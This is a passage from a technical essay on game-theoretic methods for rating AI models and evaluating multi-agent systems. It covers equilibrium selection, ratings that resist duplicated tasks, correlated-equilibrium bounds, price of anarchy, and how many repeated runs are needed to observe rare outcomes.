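In a Nash equilibrium, no action can have a positive rating, and every action the player uses has a rating of 0. The published model ratings are the ratings of the king's actions. In a stag hunt, the same formula rates hare 0 and stag −3 if the evaluator selects the equilibrium where everyone hunts hare, but stag 0 and hare −1 if the evaluator selects the one where everyone hunts stag. The choice of equilibrium can therefore determine which action ranks first.

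To select an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues follow the logit path from very noisy play to almost noiseless play. The path normally starts with equal probability on every action, so duplicating an action can change which equilibrium is selected. In the stag hunt, the path starts with a 1/2 probability of stag and leads to all hare. If the evaluator lists "hunt stag" four times and "hunt hare" once for both players, the path starts with a 4/5 probability of stag. This is above the threshold of 3/4, so the path leads to all stag, even though the copies add no new options to the game.

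Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy doesn't help. Liu and colleagues give an example based on Chicken with a severe crash. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves 11 times in 12, and this has the highest entropy of the three equilibria. Adding a second copy of "go straight" makes the mixed equilibrium the one with the lowest entropy. This happens because Shannon entropy, the usual measure, treats the two identical actions as different, so it overstates how mixed the equilibria are in which one driver always goes straight.

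The replacement, affinity entropy, takes account of how similar the actions are. Let K be a table with a 1 for each pair of identical actions and a smaller number for each pair that differ, down to 0 for pairs with nothing in common. Scaling each column of K so that its squares add up to 1 gives a new table U. In the form that the experiments use, the affinity entropy of a mixed strategy x is

H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (Ux)ᵢ².

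In the stag hunt with four copies of stag, let s be the total probability of stag and h the probability of hare. Each copy contributes (s/2)² to the sum, so the four together contribute s², and H = 1 − s² − h². H is highest when s and h are both 1/2, however the copies split s. If the logit path starts there, it again leads to all hare. In the game with models X, Y and Z, the same measure would keep Y and Z tied after someone copied Task 2.

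Liu and colleagues measure the similarity of two actions by comparing a player's payoffs from each against every combination of the other players' actions. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but when the researchers added small random differences to the copies, the rankings changed gradually.

### The test on 17 models

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 17 language models and 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order. The equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved by a place or two.

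The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way by 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings with up to 500. When they used Shannon entropy instead of affinity entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed as they added copies, even though the method still selected a single equilibrium.

The top-ranked model was also the judge, and the researchers warn that models may prefer their own answers. Resistance to duplicates would not correct this bias, because a biased judge distorts the payoffs used to compute the equilibrium. All of the models are also now out of date, so the test is evidence about the method rather than about which model is best.

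The game has many equilibria, 80 of them pure. The pure ones come from five combinations of a prompt and a king, each of which is an equilibrium with any of the 16 other models as the rebel. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro in two combinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one. An evaluator who selected one of these equilibria would rate every model on a single prompt against a single rival, and the king's model would rank first or tie for first.

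The researchers also computed 128 mixed equilibria with distinct ratings. One was the equilibrium that their method selects, and they found the other 127 with a search designed to push the ratings apart. In each of the 128, no player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating. The researchers chose how many equilibria to look for, so there may be many more.

Liu and colleagues argued for the selected equilibrium by asking what would happen if the players failed to coordinate on one of the 128. They had each player start by treating the others' equilibrium strategies as equally likely, then repeatedly shifted these beliefs towards strategies with higher expected payoffs. After 10,000 updates, they calculated each player's expected payoff from playing its part in each equilibrium. The selected equilibrium had the highest total, and no player did particularly badly in it. In the paper's terms, it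 is the least risky of the 128.

This supports the claim that the method avoids fragile equilibria, but the comparison leaves out the pure equilibria and any mixed ones that the search missed. The reason for wanting low risk is also unclear, because the king, the rebel and the prompt player are only devices for calculating a rating, unlike hunters, who can miscoordinate. A better reason to want a low-risk equilibrium may be that it tends not to depend on a few prompts.

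### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues take a different approach, which is to select the ratings without first selecting an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may be linked, as if a mediator drew a joint action from a probability distribution σ. The gain to player p from ignoring the mediator and always playing a′ is

δₚ(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [uₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − uₚ(a)].

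The distribution is an equilibrium if none of these gains is positive. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Identify the strategies whose gains cannot go any lower without raising the maximum, and fix their ratings at that value.
3. Keeping those gains fixed, make the largest remaining gain as small as possible.
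4. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Linear programs can also bound a metric over all coarse correlated equilibria.

In the game with models X, Y and Z, for example, X has a perfect score on both tasks, so the model player can never lose by switching to X, and X's gain is at least 0. If the model player always uses X, X's gain is exactly 0, and so are the gains of both tasks, because the task player gets the same payoff from either task. The algorithm fixes these three ratings at 0 but can still vary q, the probability of Task 2. The gain from switching from X to Y is q − 1, and the gain from switching to Z is −q. The larger of these two gains is smallest when q is 1/2, so Y and Z both get a rating of −0.5.

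When the copy of Task 2 is added, Y's gain depends only on the total probability of the two copies, which again has to be 0.5. The solver could put 0.5 on one copy and nothing on the other, 0.25 on each, or split it any other way. Each split is a different equilibrium, but Y and Z rate −0.5 in all of them, so it doesn't matter which one the solver finds.

The general proof works the same way. Each step has a single lowest value, even if many distributions reach it, and the ratings come from that value. Copying a strategy creates new ways to divide probability but no new combinations of gains. Marris and colleagues also prove that a strategy never gets a lower rating than one it matches or beats in every situation.

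The method's main choice is to minimise the gains, which selects the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. Marris and colleagues note that maximising the gains would also be unaffected by copies, but would probably rate everything at 0. They know of no other useful operation that copies don't affect. They also argue that such strict equilibria are a natural choice because they tend to have high payoffs, though this is not guaranteed.

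One test of deviation ratings used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. The game had two model players and a task player that earns more when the models' scores differ more. The average and Elo rankings were almost identical, but the deviation ratings put four models in joint first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was especially good at a different task.

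A company with varied needs can learn from this tie that no model in the group is better than the others at everything. A company that needs one model for a known mix of tasks would learn more from an average weighted by that mix. Liu and colleagues found a similar tie among their 17 models, three of which shared first place under a coarse correlated equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium they selected separated those three.

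### Ratings without numerical payoffs

These methods treat payoffs as exact numbers, but evaluators sometimes know only which of several models did best. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for such cases. Each player ranks its own actions for every combination of the others' actions. When the others randomize, each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by the probability of its combination. The player's best reply is the action that wins under a chosen voting rule, and the players are in equilibrium if each uses only winning actions.

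The best reply depends on the voting rule, so different rules can lead to different equilibria from the same rankings. Suppose the task player picks Task 1 with probability 0.55, where the models rank A, B, C, and Task 2 with probability 0.45, where they rank B, C, A. If the winner is the model with the most first places, the best reply is A. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so A gets 1.1 points and B gets 1.45, and the best reply is B.

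Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of voting rules, but not that there is only one. They also show that a zero-sum game may stop being zero-sum under a rule such as the Borda count. An evaluator who replaces scores with rankings can thus lose the guarantees that make Nash averaging workable.

They computed equilibria for Atari agents with two combinations of voting rules. In one, both players used grades based on quartiles, and in the other, the task player used the Borda count. They conclude that Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2017, is the strongest even when an opponent chooses the games. Earlier work had ranked it first under nine voting rules with all games weighted equally. This agreement suggests that Rainbow's position doesn't depend much on the method, which is more reassuring than a guarantee of uniqueness would be.

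### A separate equilibrium for each prompt

Another way to handle varied tasks is to give up on a single ranking. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as its own two-player zero-sum game. Each player chooses a model, and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that model's answer minus the share who prefer the other's. The models with positive probability in equilibrium are the winners for that prompt.

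To get one equilibrium per prompt, the method subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff. A common choice is

Ω(π) = (λ/2) Σⱼ πⱼ² + Σⱼ cⱼπⱼ,

where πⱼ is the probability of model j, cⱼ is the cost of using it, and λ controls how strongly the penalty favours even mixtures. This makes the equilibrium unique, but it can also change who wins. Suppose 55% of people prefer model 1 to model 2 and the costs are equal. Without the penalty, model 1 is the only winner. With λ = 0.5, the equilibrium gives model 1 a probability of 0.6 and model 2 a probability of 0.4, so both count as winners. Model 1 wins alone only if λ is 0.1 or less.

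The evaluator also has to estimate preferences for each prompt from incomplete data, since people usually see only a few of the models' answers. Ma and colleagues tested their method on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with three judges supplying the preferences. They graded its predicted winners with an F1 score, which is 1 if the predicted and actual winners match exactly. The method scored 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a single equilibrium covering all prompts. Using separate equilibria helped, but the predicted winners were still often wrong. For five driving agents, the method scored 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the single equilibrium.

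### Whether a unique rating solves the problem

All of these methods are ways to get a definite answer from a game with many equilibria. The stag hunt shows how much that answer can depend on the method. Treat hunting stag and hunting hare as the two strategies to be rated:

| Method | Stag | Hare | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the partner's two actions | 2 | 3 | Hare |
| Regret at the equilibrium on the logit path | −3 | 0 | Hare |
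| Regret at the payoff-dominant equilibrium | 0 | −1 | Stag |
| α-Rank as α becomes large | 0 | 1 | Hare |
| α-Rank with equally rare harmful steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Deviation rating | −0.75 | −0.75 | Tie |

The scales differ, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The deviation rating comes from a distribution in which both players hunt stag three-quarters of the time and both hunt hare the rest of the time. A player who always hunted stag or always hunted hare would get 0.75 less on average than by following the mediator.

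The method in each row gives a unique rating, but which strategy rates higher depends on the method. Evaluators therefore have to choose a method instead of an equilibrium.

An evaluator may still reasonably choose an equilibrium by convention, just as one adopts an average. Agents in an interaction test actually reach some equilibrium, so a convention can pick the wrong one, but the evaluation game has no such fact to get wrong. If the evaluator fixes the method before seeing the results, nobody can search through 128 equilibria for one that favours their own model. Requirements such as resistance to duplicates also give good reasons to rule out some methods.

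One could also choose a rating method for its effect on developers. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills most common among the prompts, while with equilibrium ratings they stayed balanced across skills. The simulation represents a model as a short list of skill levels, so it shows a plausible incentive rather than how real developers would respond.

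But the evaluator makes other choices before selecting an equilibrium, such as the task player's objective, and these can matter as much. Suppose a benchmark includes a broken task on which every model scores 0. If the task player is rewarded for low scores, it will always choose this task, and every model will tie at 0. If it is rewarded for separating the models, it will never choose the task. Both games may have well-defined ratings, but only the ratings from the second provide information about the models.

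The scores can also depend on an equilibrium. If each entry in the payoff table comes from a run of Battle of the Sexes, for example, it depends on which equilibrium the agents reached in that run. Every method above will produce a definite ranking from that table, but the ranking won't show that another set of runs would have produced a different table. An evaluator can check for this by refilling the table with the payoffs from the other equilibrium and seeing whether the ranking changes.

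## Calculating the range of equilibrium outcomes

An evaluator who has a payoff table for an interaction test can calculate which equilibria exist without waiting for agents to reach them. A few lines of algebra are enough for the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. But tests of AI agents rarely come with a payoff table, so the evaluator usually has to estimate one first.

### Estimating the payoff table

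In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the evaluator builds the payoff table from simulated play. The evaluator picks a limited set of strategies, runs every combination many times, and enters each player's average payoff. A strategy is a whole way of playing, such as a trained policy or a language model with a particular prompt. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), for example, uses distinct styles of play as its strategies.

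*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its collection. The bidders are interchangeable, so there are only ten combinations of strategies, and the researchers simulated each one 10,000 times. When all three offered 30%, each earned 51.5 on average. A bidder that switched alone to 50% earned 44.2, and one that switched alone to 70% earned 28.9. Everyone offering 30% is therefore an equilibrium of the estimated game, and the only one in pure strategies.

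The number of strategy combinations soon becomes a problem. Ten agents with five strategies each have almost 9.8 million combinations, or 1,001 if the agents are interchangeable. Checking whether one combination is an equilibrium takes much less work, because the evaluator needs only the payoffs for that combination and for each one that would result from a single agent switching strategies. If ten interchangeable agents all use the same strategy, the evaluator needs payoffs for only four other combinations.

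### Sampling error

Averages over a limited number of runs contain errors, which can create equilibria that the real game lacks or hide ones that it has. Suppose every entry is within ε of the true payoff. A comparison of two payoffs can then be wrong by at most 2ε. It follows that

equilibria of the real game ⊆ 2ε-equilibria of the estimate ⊆ 4ε-equilibria of the real game,

where a 2ε-equilibrium is one in which no agent could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. An evaluator who allows gains of up to 2ε in the estimated table will therefore miss no true equilibrium among the strategies tested. Some of the extra candidates will be spurious, but none is far from equilibrium in the real game.

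Wellman and colleagues also give a number of runs per combination that is enough for this accuracy:

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Here c is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff in a run, K is the number of entries in the payoff table, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one entry is off by more than ε. For a noisy stag hunt with payoffs from 0 to 4, eight entries and δ = 0.05, setting ε = 0.25 requires 739 runs per combination. Halving ε requires four times as many runs.

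Allowing for error widens the equilibrium range. Suppose the estimated table matches the stag hunt exactly, but the evaluator knows only that each entry is within 0.25 of its true value. Two hunters who each choose stag half the time average 2.5 each, and either could gain 0.5 by always hunting hare. Their strategies now count as a possible equilibrium, so the bottom of the range falls from 6 to 5. The total adds two estimated payoffs, so it could be off by another 0.5, and a cautious evaluator would report a range of 4.5 to 8.5.

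These guarantees are often pessimistic. In a small auction game with only 20 runs per combination, the theoretical error bound was about 5.6, too large to be useful. Wellman and colleagues then used bootstrapping, which redraws the recorded payoffs at random, with repeats allowed, to see how much the results could vary. They estimated that a player could gain about 0.24 on average by leaving the equilibrium they had found, but the true figure was 0.01. Bootstrapping this gain shows how far to trust an equilibrium already found, but doesn't detect equilibria missing from the estimated game.

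Evaluators can also get more information from each run. In a supply-chain contest where one run took seven hours of processor time, researchers adjusted payoffs for luck in consumer demand, which reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

### Missing strategies

More runs can't correct for a strategy that the evaluator left out. Suppose a hunter can also steal. A thief gets 5 if their partner hunts stag, leaving the partner with nothing, and gets 0 otherwise. The table shows the row player's payoff.

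| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steal | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All stag is no longer an equilibrium, because either hunter would gain 1 by stealing. This leaves all hare as the only equilibrium, so an evaluator who tested only stag and hare would report a range of 6 to 8 when the only equilibrium total is 6. Omitting a strategy can also make the range too narrow. If two hunters could catch a bear worth 10 to each, and a lone bear hunter got nothing, there would be another equilibrium with a total of 20.

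Adding a strategy doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies, which the evaluator adds to the table one at a time. At the equilibrium of the table with one strategy, a player could gain 3 by switching to a strategy not yet in the table. The possible gain rises to 4 with two strategies and 5 with three, then falls to zero when the fourth is added.

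The double oracle method is a common way to look for missing strategies. It finds an equilibrium of the current table, searches for each player's best reply among all possible strategies, adds those replies to the table and repeats. When no reply improves on the table's equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium of the full game. A widely used version, policy-space response oracles, finds the replies with reinforcement learning.

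This confirms one equilibrium but can miss the rest of the range. If the stag hunt table starts with hare alone, the best reply to hare is hare, so the search stops without trying stag. An evaluator should therefore start the search from several different sets of strategies, including cooperative ones. The steered search by Nguyen and colleagues, which looks for equilibria with high welfare, could help find the top of the range. An evaluator could steer a similar search towards low welfare to find the bottom.

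### Support enumeration

Once the table is complete, support enumeration can find every equilibrium of a small game. A strategy's support is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a possible support for each player.
2. Find probabilities for the second player that make all actions in the first player's support pay the same, and do the reverse for the second player's support.
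3. Reject the pair of supports if the equations have no solution or any probability isn't positive.
4. Reject it if an action outside a player's support would pay that player more. Otherwise, the result is an equilibrium.

In the hunt with stealing, one pair of supports to check is stag and hare for both players. Steps 2 and 3 give the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag with probability 3/4. But stealing pays 5 × 3/4 = 3.75, while stag and hare each pay 3, so the candidate fails the last step. The evaluator repeats this for every other pair of supports and finds that the only equilibrium is the one in which both players hunt hare.

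In most two-player games, checking pairs of supports of equal size is enough. When each player has n actions, there are "2n choose n" minus 1 such pairs, according to the documentation for *support_enumeration*, a routine in the open-source economics library QuantEcon. That is 19 pairs for three actions, 184,755 for ten and about 138 billion for twenty. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) therefore uses restricted sets of actions where exact enumeration is impractical.

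The shortcut can miss equilibria in degenerate games, where some mix of k actions has more than k best replies. The rating game with models X, Y and Z is degenerate because both tasks are best replies to model X. Such ties are common when the payoffs are just wins and losses.

With three or more players, the equations are harder to solve because they multiply the other players' probabilities together. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* describes how the software package Gambit solves a system of polynomial equations for each choice of supports.

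### Why large games are hard

A better algorithm might check fewer supports, but there are strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm is fast on all games. Daskalakis and colleagues in 2006 and Chen and colleagues in 2009 showed that finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Marris and colleagues note that the 2009 result also applies to finding close approximations of an equilibrium.

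The standard methods are impractically slow on some games. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) constructs a family of such games in which one player has m actions and the other has 3m. Testing supports in random order takes almost four times as long for each increase of 1 in m. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which follows a path to a single equilibrium, also takes exponentially long on these games.

To find the range of equilibrium outcomes, an evaluator has to solve computationally hard problems. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, even if it has only two players with identical roles. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium reaches a given total payoff. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists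 believe that no fast general method for solving them exists.

Their proof can be adapted to the worst equilibrium. It turns a logic puzzle into a game in which both players choosing a fallback action is always an equilibrium, and other equilibria exist only if the puzzle has a solution. We can then subtract a large amount from each player's payoff whenever the other player doesn't choose the fallback. Players can't affect their own penalty, so the equilibria stay the same, but any besides the fallback equilibrium now have a very low total payoff. Deciding whether a very bad equilibrium exists is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

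Counting the equilibria remains hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1, according to *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019).

These results concern the hardest cases, and many small tests are easy to solve. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) shows that in two-player games, if a claim that the equilibrium is unique, or that every equilibrium gives at least a certain payoff, is false, it has a short disproof: a pair of supports that yields a counterexample. An evaluator can therefore prove that a bad equilibrium exists by finding one, but searching for a while without finding one proves very little.

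### Bounds from linear programs

For guaranteed limits on the range, an evaluator can use the coarse correlated equilibria behind deviation ratings, in which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. For the stag hunt, let a be the probability that both hunt stag, b that only the first does, c that only the second does, and d that neither does. The first hunter's expected payoff is 4a + 3c + 3d. It must be at least as high as the payoff from always hunting stag, 4(a + c), and from always hunting hare, 3. With the same conditions for the second hunter, the constraints simplify to

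- c ≤ 3d and b ≤ 3d, so that neither hunter gains by always hunting stag;
- 3b ≤ a and 3c ≤ a, so that neither gains by always hunting hare;
- a + b + c + d = 1, with no probability below zero.

All of these are linear, and so is the expected total payoff, 8a + 3b + 3c + 6d. Solving two linear programs therefore gives its lowest and highest values, and the time required grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

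The answers here are easy to verify by hand. Subtracting 6(a + b + c + d), which equals 6, from the total gives

total − 6 = 2a − 3b − 3c = (a − 3b) + (a − 3c).

The constraints keep both brackets at zero or above, so the total payoff is at least 6, which is reached when all players choose hare. The total is never above 8, which is reached when all players choose stag.

These bounds include every Nash equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. Unlike the set of Nash equilibria, the set of coarse correlated equilibria is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For example, a coin toss that sends both hunters to stag or both to hare satisfies all the constraints, but no pair of independent strategies produces it. The set also contains the 40-to-60 mix of stag and hare runs from the opening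 section, which has an average total of 6.8.

The same method works for any metric that is an average over joint actions, such as the stag rate or the share of mismatches, but it doesn't directly cover others, such as the ratio of two agents' average payoffs. If the table is an estimate, the evaluator can loosen each constraint by 2ε to avoid excluding a true equilibrium. With many agents, the table can be too large, since each joint action needs its own probability.

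In other games, the bounds can be much wider than the Nash range. Take Chicken with payoffs of 6 each if both swerve, 0 each if neither does, and 7 for the driver who goes straight and 2 for the one who swerves otherwise:

| Total payoff in Chicken | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | 9 | 9.33 |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | 7.2 | 10.5 |

The highest total comes from a distribution in which both drivers swerve half the time and exactly one swerves the other half. The lowest comes from one in which both go straight a fifth of the time and exactly one swerves the rest of the time. Drivers who choose independently can't produce either distribution in equilibrium. From these bounds, an evaluator can conclude that the total is at least 7, but not whether it is at least 8, even though every Nash equilibrium reaches 8.

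Coarse correlated equilibria can even consist entirely of actions that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose two programs earn 1 each for using the same file format, and each format has a wasteful version that costs its user 0.1. If a coin toss assigns both programs to the wasteful version of one format or the other, each earns 0.9. A program that committed to the efficient version of one format would match only half the time and earn 0.5, so the constraints hold. Yet each program could always save 0.1 by using the efficient version of whichever format the coin picked. The share of wasteful choices is 0 in every Nash equilibrium of this game, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 in a coarse correlated equilibrium.

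An evaluator can exclude this case by also requiring that no agent gains by replacing one recommended action with another. The result is a correlated equilibrium, and its constraints are also linear. When each player has only two actions, the added requirement excludes nothing, so it doesn't narrow the range in Chicken.

A tighter range isn't always better. If agents learn to have almost no regret, over time, about not having used one fixed action throughout, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, so the wider bounds are the relevant ones. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of these learning algorithms can settle on actions that are always inferior, although the proof uses algorithms designed to do so.

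### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Researchers often summarise an equilibrium range with two ratios. When higher payoffs are better, they are

price of anarchy = best possible total / total at the worst equilibrium,

price of stability = best possible total / total at the best equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 8/6 = 4/3 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. The gap is due to equilibrium selection, because the best outcome is an equilibrium but the agents may not reach it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both ratios are 6/2 = 3. Better selection can't help there, since the only equilibrium is mutual defection. When outcomes are costs, both ratios are inverted so that 1 is still the best value.

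The ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. If every hunter received an extra 10 points whatever happened, the equilibria and incentives would stay the same, but the price of anarchy would fall from 1.33 to 28/26, or about 1.08. If the evaluator instead counted only gains above the 3 that hare guarantees, the worst total would be 0 and the ratio would be infinite. Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar result for congestion games, in which agents choose among resources that become more costly as more agents use them. When costs rise linearly, the price of anarchy is usually at most 5/2. This limit disappears if the cost line may start below zero, even when all costs that can occur are positive. An evaluator should therefore report the range in the metric's own units and treat the ratio as a supplement.

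### Whether worst-case equilibria matter

Piliouras and colleagues also object that the equilibria behind these worst-case figures may never occur. They examined well-known congestion games constructed to show that the 5/2 limit can't be improved. Such a game reaches the limit exactly only if each agent is indifferent between its action in the bad equilibrium and a better one, which makes the bad equilibrium unstable. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, its basin of attraction has zero volume, so agents with randomly chosen starting points would almost never end there. In a three-player example, learning moves the agents away from the bad equilibrium whenever they start by mixing their actions.

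The argument has limited force against a strict equilibrium, in which any agent that switches alone does worse. Piliouras and colleagues accept that strict equilibria normally attract learning agents, but argue that if their examples were changed just enough to make the bad equilibrium strict, only a tiny share of starting points would lead to it. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which every agent hunts hare is strict, and best-reply dynamics reach it from three-quarters of starting points. But the argument matters a great deal in Nash's version of Battle of the Sexes. The total payoff is 3 at both pure equilibria and −0.5 at the unstable mixed one, so excluding the mixed equilibrium reduces the range to a single value.

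*Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) tested how often bad equilibria occur in 18,000 randomly generated problems. Two to six agents each chose one of up to nine resources, and the group's score was the total value of the resources chosen by at least one agent. Each agent's payoff was the value it added to that score. The problems were small enough that Wesley and Brown could find every pure equilibrium by checking all the combinations. They then had agents take turns switching to their best replies, in every possible order.

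Theory guarantees that an equilibrium in these problems achieves at least half of the best possible score. The worst one that Wesley and Brown found achieved 51.5%, and most were far better. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria had different scores, the results were:

| Share of the best possible score | Reached by best replies | All pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Worst case in each problem, averaged | 92.6% | 91.1% |

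Best replies favoured the better equilibria, but only slightly. The scores were high mainly because very bad equilibria were rare in these random problems. The agents' payoffs also followed the group's score closely, which is seldom true of agents built by competing companies. With different payoffs, as in the stag hunt, best replies can favour the worse equilibrium.

One compromise is to weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin. If players start from uniformly drawn points and take turns playing best replies, the stag hunt's expected total payoff is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5, which gives an average price of anarchy of 1.23. But an evaluator may not know a deployed system's learning rule or starting points.

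A safety test may need to consider the worst equilibrium even if agents seldom reach it. If one group in 10,000 ends in a harmful equilibrium and an operator runs a million groups, about 100 will end there. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, even if the average outcome is near the optimum.

An adversary can also make a rare outcome common. Suppose 80 of 100 agents in a stag hunt always start by hunting stag. Since this is above the 75% threshold, every test ends in all stag. If an adversary gets six of those agents to hunt hare, the share drops to 74% and the rest of the group moves to hare. The basin's size under random starting points is irrelevant when an adversary can choose where the group starts.

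Accidents can have similar effects. Wesley and Brown also removed some agents' ability to see what others were doing, as a communications failure might. When agents had full information and chose best replies, their group's score never fell to half of the best possible score. When they lost varying amounts of information, the worst result was at or below half in 3.93% of about 270,000 problems. Some of these problems had no equilibrium, and the agents kept switching.

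Unstable equilibria deserve less weight in such a test, because an adversary would usually have to keep interfering to hold agents there. But they can still cause some harm. In one simulation by Piliouras and colleagues, agents that came near the bad equilibrium slowed down before moving away, so a short deployment could end while they were still close to it.

Outcomes can also be worse than every equilibrium in the range. Piliouras and colleagues show that in congestion games with very many agents, learners that react too strongly to delays can keep overshooting the only equilibrium, and their average cost can be far higher than it would be there. An evaluator who finds that every equilibrium is acceptable still has to check that the agents converge to one.

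## Finding equilibria by repeated runs, and reporting them

For many AI systems, nobody can write down or estimate a payoff table. The agents may exchange free text, use tools and change their approach over hundreds of steps, so there is no short list of strategies to put in the table. An evaluator can still run the agents repeatedly and see how they end up behaving. This can reveal several equilibria, but it can't prove that there are no others.

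### How many runs it takes to see an outcome

Suppose each run ends in a particular outcome with probability q. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, five runs miss the outcome 77% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to bring that below 5%.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
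|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 21% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 97% | 2,995 |

The formula also works in reverse. If an outcome hasn't appeared in n runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. After 30 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly one in ten.

Published experiments often use fewer runs than this. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 learning algorithms on 20 games that mix cooperation and competition, with seven random seeds for each combination. If an outcome has a 5% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a 70% chance that seven runs will miss it.

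Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published the result of every run. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. In one condition, position 0 paid 6, position 12 paid 8.4, and agents got a bonus of 1 for sharing a position with neighbours. The average positions in the eight runs were 10.0, 13.0, 13.0, 12.0, 14.6, 0.3, 10.0 and 12.0. Seven groups gathered at or near position 12 and one gathered at 0, which readers couldn't tell from the overall mean of 10.59. Someone who stopped after the first five runs would have seen only one outcome. Eight runs are still too few to estimate precisely how often groups gather at 0, since the 95% interval for one run in eight goes from 0.3% to 53%.

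### Why the run is the unit

Agents in a group influence one another, so a group of 24 doesn't give 24 independent observations of which convention groups reach. Suppose ten groups of 24 play the naming game, and four settle on M and six on Q. Counting agents gives 96 of 240 using M, with a 95% interval of 34% to 46%, while counting groups gives 4 of 10, with an interval of 12% to 74%. The wider interval is correct because all the agents in a group share one outcome. Counting messages would narrow the interval further without adding information about how often groups settle on M.

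Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recorded 691,200 encounters between agents, but their statistical tests used one average from each of their 432 runs. Runs must also be independent. If agents keep memories from one run to the next, an early accident can affect all the later results. Replaying stored model responses lets other people check the analysis, but it doesn't add new runs.

### Why more seeds may not help

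Changing the random seed changes the chance events in a run but not the starting condition. In the stag hunt where 80% of agents start on stag and the rest switch to best replies, no run ends in all hare. The probability q of that outcome is 0, so the chance of missing it is 1 however many runs are done.

As in the stag hunt, q also depends on how the agents learn. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves this for two learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The share of starting points that lead to one particular equilibrium can range from 1/16 to 3/4, depending on how fast the agents learn and how readily they switch strategies.

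Repeated runs reach only equilibria that attract the agents, even when the starting points are widely scattered. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), 79.6% of 2,000 random starts ended in one equilibrium and 20.4% in another. Solving the equations directly revealed a third, unstable equilibrium that none of the runs had reached.

### A procedure

An evaluator can combine ordinary runs with runs that start in chosen places:

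1. Run the agents from varied starting histories, with different prompts, partners and group sizes.
2. Group the end states, and treat each group as a candidate equilibrium. Add any candidates that theory or a search suggests.
3. Start new runs inside each candidate and see whether the agents stay.
4. Change one agent's behaviour at a time and see whether that agent gains.
5. Report each end state with its frequency, its metric and its persistence.

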